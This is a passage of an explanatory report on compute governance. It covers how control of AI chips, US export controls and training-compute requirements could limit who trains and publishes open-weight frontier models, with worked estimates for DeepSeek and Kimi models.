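# Limiting who can produce frontier AI weights through training compute and chip access

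## How can control of chips limit who publishes AI models?

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to influence who develops artificial intelligence and on what terms. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.) In the best-known case, the United States prohibited the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Compute governance could also limit who publishes models that anyone can download. Developers cannot take back such a model after publishing it, so some researchers and officials want to intervene before the model exists, by controlling the chips needed to train it.

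### Weights, and why publishing them is final

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and modify the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) orders developers' options from least to most sharing. A developer can keep the model entirely to itself, let outsiders send it requests through an app or a programming interface, let them download the weights, or release the training data and code as well. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models. People often call them "open source", though most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

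Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a model on request. This deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can post it again. The developer also can't fix copies already in circulation, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Safety training is also easy to remove. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who needed only $200 and a single graphics chip to undo the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, after which it complied with harmful requests in the vast majority of cases. Open-weight developers themselves accept that release is final. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has several contributors from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, calls release "one-directional" because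 a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision.

Releasing a model's weights can still be the right decision. It lets hospitals use the model while keeping patient records on their own machines, academics study its inner workings, and speakers of a small language adapt it to their needs. Bengio and colleagues say these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for weighing the harms and benefits before each release, and calls it irresponsible to publish weights capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. The argument over chips concerns "release-worthy models", meaning those near the upper end of this range of capability, which are capable enough to raise the question of whether to withhold them.

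### From chip factory to published weights

A release-worthy model comes at the end of a long industrial chain. At each link some party could refuse to go on.

| Step | What happens | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the only machines of the kind that print the most advanced chips | ASML; governments that license its exports |
| Chips | Nvidia and a few others design AI chips; TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them | The designer; the manufacturer; governments with authority over either |
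| Shipment | Sellers and resellers send chips to buyers, often abroad | The seller; the exporting government, by refusing a licence |
| Data centre | An owner installs thousands of chips with power and cooling | The owner; authorities that grant permits and electricity |
| Cloud account | A developer without enough chips rents them | The cloud provider |
| Training run | The developer runs the chips for weeks or months | The developer; a regulator, where the law requires approval |
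| Weights | The developer stores the finished file | The developer, so long as nobody steals it |
| Publication | The developer posts the file for download | The developer; its government; in part, the hosting site |

The heavy, expensive hardware at the start of the AI supply chain, which few firms can make, is easier to restrict than the file of weights at the end. In the United States, restricting weights is also legally difficult because it is unclear whether they count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises anyone designing a licensing system for weights to include free-speech protections in either case.

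The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most here, have also shown little wish to block the publication of weights. American companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the voluntary federal review of new frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their day), according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both the encouragement of open source and for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes both aims seriously and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

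Once a model's weights are published, nobody can refuse a user access to them. Regulators could try to police how people use the model, as they do with most products, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for the worst risks. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, which makes it very hard to find. Even a small deployment can do great harm, because one user who designs a pathogen with a model's help can pass the design to anyone. They conclude that regulators need rules on development as well as use.

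### Why one publisher is enough

Suppose ten companies can each train a model that would be dangerous in public hands, and nine keep theirs private. If the tenth publishes its model, the world is in much the same position as if all ten had published. The nine only delayed that outcome until the tenth was ready.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations like this, where several agents can each take a step that affects all the others, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step is good. They show that even if every agent wants only the common good, the step is taken more often than is optimal, because judgements vary and the most optimistic agent in effect makes the decision.

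The chance that at least one developer publishes a model rises quickly with the number of developers. If each of *n* developers publishes with probability *p*, independently of the rest, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10 per cent, it is 41 per cent for five developers, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty. Independence is a simplification, since real developers watch one another. Their motives are also not purely altruistic, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) mentions competitive and geopolitical pressures that discourage any single developer from holding back.

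Lowering either *p* or *n* would bring the total down. Lowering *p* means persuading every capable developer, in every country, and keeping them persuaded. Lowering *n* means shrinking the group of capable developers. If a handful of suppliers and the governments over them can decide who gets enough chips, they can do this without the consent of those they leave out. This is the main appeal of acting early. Agreement among a few chip-producing countries is hard, but it looks easier than agreement among all present and future AI companies.

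However, this arithmetic makes limiting chips look somewhat more effective than it is. Chip limits sort developers by nationality or wealth rather than by their willingness to publish. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025; US export controls don't prevent either company from doing this. A smaller *n* also leaves frontier AI in fewer hands, whereas Tse and colleagues claim wider distribution of power as one of the main benefits of open weights. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour using compute to govern AI, list concentration of power among the serious risks of doing so.

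### The argument in four premises

Put formally, the case for limiting publication through chips runs as follows:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Authorities can count the chips that supply it, and can withhold them.
3. Few firms make or rent out those chips.
4. A developer cut off from them has no adequate substitute.

If all four hold, whoever controls the chips decides who can train frontier models, and therefore who can publish one. Sastry and colleagues originally stated the first three in full, while writing about AI governance in general, with open release as one concern among many.

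Control of chips can limit who publishes AI models only if training those models takes a lot of compute. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For notable models, it doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Falling prices explain only a small part of this growth, since the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. The rest came from spending on ever larger collections of chips. Developers spent more because the returns were dependable: measured performance improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, a regularity known as scaling laws. This applies to general-purpose models, but specialised ones can need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading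 model in 2023. If a small biological model turned out to be dangerous, control of chips would do little to limit who could produce it.

Chips can be counted and withheld from developers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, which makes it difficult to hide. Chips also have published speeds, so an inspector can add up their computing power, and a chip that one company is using is not available to another. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed, because a method spreads as easily as the paper that describes it. However, counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. Satellite images can identify a data centre but cannot show whether its machines are training a model or serving web pages. *Hardware-Level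 Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and cloud computing. In 2020 TSMC held roughly 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips, and around 2023 Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, dominated cloud computing outside China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this concentration with that of nuclear technology, the usual model for a control regime. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Ansari warns that the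 period in which chip manufacture is concentrated enough for control is getting shorter. Controls may shorten it further, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

Sastry and colleagues do not claim that AI chips lack an adequate substitute. They list several ways around a chip limit: smuggling, renting from a cloud abroad, using more chips of a lower grade, finding better algorithms, and building a separate supply chain. Most of the dispute about chip controls is over how good these substitutes are.

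*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is about withholding finished models, but its reasoning about multiple routes also applies to chips. If each route has a constant rate of success per year and the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. An excluded developer with three routes, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, would have an expected wait of eight months. Closing one route completely would raise that to twelve months, and closing two would raise it to two years. A control that fully closes one route can therefore add little delay while others stay open. The added delay is probably even smaller than this calculation suggests, because a developer who finds one route shut will put more effort into the rest.

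### Preventing, delaying and informing

Governments have three main tools. Export controls bar chips from going to certain countries or buyers, or attach conditions to the sale. Know-your-customer rules require cloud providers to find out who a customer is, and who owns it, before renting out chips. Reporting rules require developers to tell an authority about any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute.

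Limits on training compute and chip access vary widely in what they can achieve, and arguments about them often go wrong because one side is talking about prevention and the other about delay. A limit *prevents* if the developer never obtains weights with the capability in question. It *delays* if the developer obtains them later than it otherwise would have. It only *informs* if an authority learns about the training run but the run goes ahead as planned.

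Prevention is the most demanding aim. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes what worldwide prevention might require: a registry that tracks every advanced chip, licences that chips need to keep working, and tamper-proof caps on the number of operations they perform. It does not assume that the political will or mature technology exists yet. Ansari reports an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, with another four years needed before enough chips have them.

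Whether chip controls can do more than delay a developer depends partly on which capability is the concern. Each year, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. A developer short of chips may therefore stay behind the leaders for as long as the shortage lasts, but still reach every level they have passed some time later. If the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, a chip limit delays when someone can publish a model that has it, which is useful if others use the time to prepare.

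Commey objects that restriction delays only those who lack another way to get the capability. A state agency can steal weights or train on a rival model's outputs, which the volunteers who maintain a piece of widely used software usually cannot do. In the baseline of Commey's model, the sophisticated attacker finds a substitute in about 1.05 years on average and the defender in about 1.43. These values are assumptions chosen for illustration. Commey states that the result does not prove release is better, because withholding weights still hampers opportunistic attackers who have no other route.

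Reporting training runs limits who can publish a model only if someone can act on the reports. Belfield outlines how reporting could develop into such a limit. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and finally need a regulator's authorisation before deploying a high-risk model. In return for taking part, they would get access to advanced chips.

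Governments wrote the existing chip controls for national security, so any effect they have had on the open release of models is a side effect. The American controls are meant to slow the technological progress of rival states, above all their militaries. They apply equally to a Chinese company that publishes its weights and one that keeps them secret, and they don't limit the chips available to an American company that publishes. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

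## How much computing power does a release-worthy model require?

The case for limiting publication through chips rests first on the premise that training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute. The best open-weight models of 2026 took less than that premise suggests. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish their weights, probably trained their largest models with final runs of 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Two or three thousand of Nvidia's recent chips can finish a run at the lower end of that range in two to three months. The largest American runs used dozens of times as much compute. However, the final run is only part of the compute a developer uses, and the total it needs also depends on what "release-worthy" means.

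### Six operations per parameter per token

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter (another word for a weight). The computer then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

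*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens.

A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models of the past two years are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the router picks six experts out of 384, and one more expert handles every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. *N* counts only active parameters because the others add no computation for that token.

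A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory or networking. The inactive parameters must still be stored. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which needs as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. At two bytes each, V4-Pro's parameters alone would fill the memory of 40 H100s, and training needs several times more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers must spread the experts over many chips and connect those chips with fast links.

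For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table applies it to four later models.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
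| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 |

The V4 figures come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the Kimi figures come from Moonshot's reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026). The K3 abstract gives no token count, so the table uses an assumed number between K2's and V4-Pro's. Anyone who downloads a model can check its active parameters but must rely on the developer for the token count.

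The formula slightly understates the total for models trained on long texts, because it omits the computation needed to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of up to a million tokens, though it started with sequences of 4,000.

### From operations to chips and months

To find how many chips a run needs, divide its FLOP by what one chip achieves in the time available:

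chips = *C* ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

V3 is a good test, because DeepSeek disclosed its hardware: 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), which comes to 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its rated speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Spread over the disclosed hours, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP comes to 33 per cent of that speed. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's rated speed is higher, so by that measure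 utilisation was lower.)

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, had a similar utilisation. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of 35 per cent. Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The match with Llama is mildly reassuring, since a false chip count would probably have produced an odd utilisation, but it would not reveal a false token count. The two models also show how much computing power a mixture of experts saves. They trained on similar numbers of tokens, but V3 has about an eleventh of Llama's active parameters and took about an eleventh of the GPU-hours.

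At V3's efficiency, V4-Pro's main run would take 8.2 million H800-hours, or about five and a half months on the cluster that trained V3. Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H800, are about two and a half times as fast. At 35 per cent utilisation, roughly 2,100 of them could complete the run in two months, or 1,400 in three.

Unemployment Labs published somewhat higher estimates in November 2026, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, after finding traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights. Its best estimates are 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro and 2,000 to 3,000 for Kimi K3, both over two to three months, and 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash over six to eight weeks. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the true 2,048. But the newer estimates have wide ranges, from 750 to 6,000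 chips for V4-Pro and from 1,000 to 8,000 for K3. V4-Pro's token count is public, so most of its range must come from other unknowns, such as the number format, the utilisation and the length of the run.

Fewer chips can do the same work if they run for longer. A Korean team on a government-backed project had 512 Blackwell chips for about 70 days. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team calculated how many operations this would allow and then designed a model to fit. At 35 per cent utilisation, the budget is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as for V4-Flash.

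The GPU time costs little by the industry's standards. DeepSeek priced V3's GPU-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, V3 would cost $4 million to $8 million, and V4-Pro, on the same chips, $12 million to $25 million. Buying the hardware costs much more, though the owner can reuse it. Unemployment Labs assumes $70,000 for each Blackwell chip and puts the largest cluster it studied at $150 million to $200 million.

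V4-Pro's cluster is also tiny compared with world production. It is about as fast as perhaps 5,700 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists shipments of Google's TPUs, one of several families of AI chips, equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. To prevent a run like V4-Pro's, rather than just make it slower or more expensive, a government has to stop leaks of well under one per cent of global supply.

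### The largest closed runs

Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish parameter or token counts. When it can, Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from the chips used and the length of the run. Otherwise it infers compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested the benchmark method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

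| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 15 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 47 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | nearly 10^27 | about 100 |

Grok 4 was the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary as of mid-2026. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is from the New York Times, as cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). Training runs above 10^26 FLOP are becoming common. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed that level, and if the trend holds there will be about 30 by the start of 2027.

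Training V4-Pro took less than half the compute used for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, and about a fiftieth of that used for Grok 4. Yet DeepSeek judges that its model's reasoning trails the closed frontier by only three to six months. K3 seems to have come closer. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* quotes a score of 57.1 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time. Moonshot, K3's developer, says the model trails the strongest closed models.

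A fifty-fold difference in compute did not put the closed models years ahead of V4 and K3. Better methods and copying from stronger models explain part of this, but the comparison also exaggerates the difference in the compute needed. The closed totals may include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training which the 6*ND* figures for V4 and K3 omit. More importantly, a frontier model could have been produced with less compute than the largest run of the day used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest model in early 2025, disappointed people inside the industry. OpenAI's old pattern of growth would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's main run, but the company broke the pattern. Nobody outside the closed labs knows how little compute their best models could have been trained with.

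### Experiments, failed runs, post-training and users

The final training run usually accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Before it, the developer trains many smaller models to learn which ideas work, generates synthetic training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies.

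| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are both Chinese developers. MiniMax's share is high partly because of an expensive video model, and falls to about 12 per cent without it. If DeepSeek spent in similar proportions, and V4-Pro had been its only final run of the year, it would have needed 4,000 to 10,000 H800s running all year. That is a much bigger target for chip controls than 2,048 chips running for a few months.

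This requirement may not be fixed, however. A company behind the frontier can learn from others which experiments are worth running, so it should spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and their sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. If followers can skip most of the experiments, the smaller number is closer to the compute needed to publish a near-frontier model.

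The formula also counts only the tokens that contributed to the finished model. DeepSeek had trouble keeping V4's training stable. The model's error would suddenly jump, and engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy, losing the training done since. DeepSeek eventually found two techniques that prevented this, but says it doesn't fully understand why they work. Moonshot reports that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jumps. A developer can't know in advance whether its run will be stable, so it needs some compute in reserve.

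Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, used to require almost no additional compute. For V3, it took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours. It now involves a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot did much the same for K3 with nine specialists and created 51.2 million isolated virtual computers for training and testing. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for a main training run but at most 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of the time writing out its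 attempts. Estimates from 6*ND* therefore miss more of the total for a 2026 model than they did for V3.

Serving users also takes chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of compute. But a company can publish weights and leave it to others to run the model, so only the chips used for research and training matter for limiting publication.

### Near today's best, or above a fixed level of danger?

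A model can be "release-worthy" in a relative sense, because it is close to the best of its day, or in an absolute sense, because it can do some particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into well-defended software, regardless of what other models can do.

Epoch AI estimates that the leaders' training compute grows about fivefold a year, so chip controls are strongest against a developer trying to stay near the frontier. But it also estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take about *C*/3^*t* after *t* years. This roughly fits the difference between GPT-4 and V3. V3 came out 21 months later and was the better model, with about a sixth of the compute, while a threefold annual fall predicts a seventh. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2, released a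 year before, which is also close to Epoch AI's estimate. V4-Flash took less compute than V3, and DeepSeek found that even before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks.

At this rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute that a capability requires would have enough in about two years without obtaining another chip. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of using AI at a given level of performance is also falling, faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

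Tests of hacking ability show how much the two definitions can differ. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 per cent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 was well behind the best closed models on this test, and that it completed a longer attack scenario in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would not have had the same help.

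K3 is clearly second-rate at hacking relative to leading models, but in absolute terms a success rate of one in ten may be enough, since an attacker can try again. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

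Anyone who limits chip access to keep a particular ability out of published models therefore has to tighten the limit every year. Suppose the ability takes a training run the size of V4-Pro's, which is about 2,000 Blackwell chips for two months. If the threefold trend continues, it will take about 700 chips next year, 220 the year after and 75 in the third year. A cluster of 75 chips is far easier to buy, rent or hide than one of 2,000.

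## What do US chip export controls forbid?

US export controls forbid anyone from supplying China with advanced AI chips without a licence from the Commerce Department. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre that will rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 Nvidia B200 chips provide. The controls affect open-weight models only by making chips harder to get, because they don't restrict what anyone trains or publishes.

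### Threshold, destination, licence and review policy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Each control sets a technical threshold that determines which chips it covers, and lists the destinations it applies to. The strictest chip rules apply to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. Anyone who wants to send a covered chip to one of these places must apply for a licence.

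BIS decides licence applications under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses nearly all of them. Under "case-by-case" review, it considers each on its merits and can attach conditions. A change of policy can matter as much as a change of threshold. Nvidia needed a licence to sell its H200 chip to China in 2025 and still needs one, but BIS now reviews those applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

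The controls also apply outside the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States, but US law covers them because it extends to foreign products made with American technology. It also covers resale between foreign countries and transfers within one. A dealer in Singapore who sends servers on to Shenzhen needs a US licence, just as Nvidia would.

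A Chinese company can't escape the controls by taking delivery abroad. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to supply the controlled chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is. BIS restated this in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, says the reminder was needed because of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

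### Total processing performance

The controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Most chips can work with numbers of several lengths, and BIS uses the length that gives the highest result. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, as they do in the formula for training compute. BIS ignores the extra speed some chips reach when many of the numbers are zero, though manufacturers often advertise the higher figure.

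An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion, which gives a TPP of 36,000. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's TPP roughly the same across number formats. The B200 is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each number is a quarter as long, so its TPP is still 36,000.

TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips. Both speeds affect how useful the chip is for AI, and Nvidia has twice designed a chip for China to stay within a limit that did not cover one of them.

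| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
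| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

### From the H800 to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS now calls TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, just exceeded the first threshold and exactly met the second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence because it exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second.

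BIS dropped the connection test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which ended sales of the H800. BIS also limited performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips instead. Weaker chips faced lighter controls, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of ordinary density.

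Nvidia then built the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. It has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed but faster memory. Memory speed often matters more than computing speed when a model generates text, because the chip must keep fetching weights from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for a main training run but good for serving users and useful for reinforcement learning, which also involves generating text.

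In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and connection speeds. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude the B200. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, whose export the government had stopped nine months earlier. Licences come with conditions, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,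 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Renting to Chinese companies from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from buying. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could import B200s and let a developer in Beijing use all of them.

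BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

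Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** The 12,000,000 limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator can't put 300 B200s in each of five connected buildings and count them separately.
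- **Later changes of use.** Suppose a data centre buys 2,000 B200s for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer. It needs a licence at that point, even though no chip has moved. The duty applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export.
- **No exemption for small US content.** Foreign products with only a small share of American parts usually fall outside US export rules. Here, an American chip stays under control after someone builds it into a foreign server.

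Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS warns that those without one may "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than an order to stop, probably because an existing service may not involve any new chip shipments. The threat still matters to data centres that plan to buy the next generation of chips.

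The new requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shopping and social media companies show their users. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The chips used for them can also train a language model, so the exemption works only if someone can tell how a customer is using the chips.

The rule also appears not to cover data centres in the United States. BIS refers to "overseas data centers", and Nvidia is not exporting a chip when it sells one to a company in Texas. A Chinese developer renting chips in a US data centre would therefore not trigger this licence requirement.

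### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

Dividing the threshold by a B200's 36,000 gives 333 chips. The number is 300 for the slightly faster version Nvidia sells in its GB200 systems, and about 758 for the H100.

The length of a training run at the threshold doesn't depend on which of these chips a developer rents. For 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 35 per cent utilisation, close to the figures for V3 and Llama 3.1, the chips would achieve about 2.6 × 10^17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so:

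9.7 × 10^24 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35) ≈ 3.7 × 10^7 seconds, or 14 months

The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
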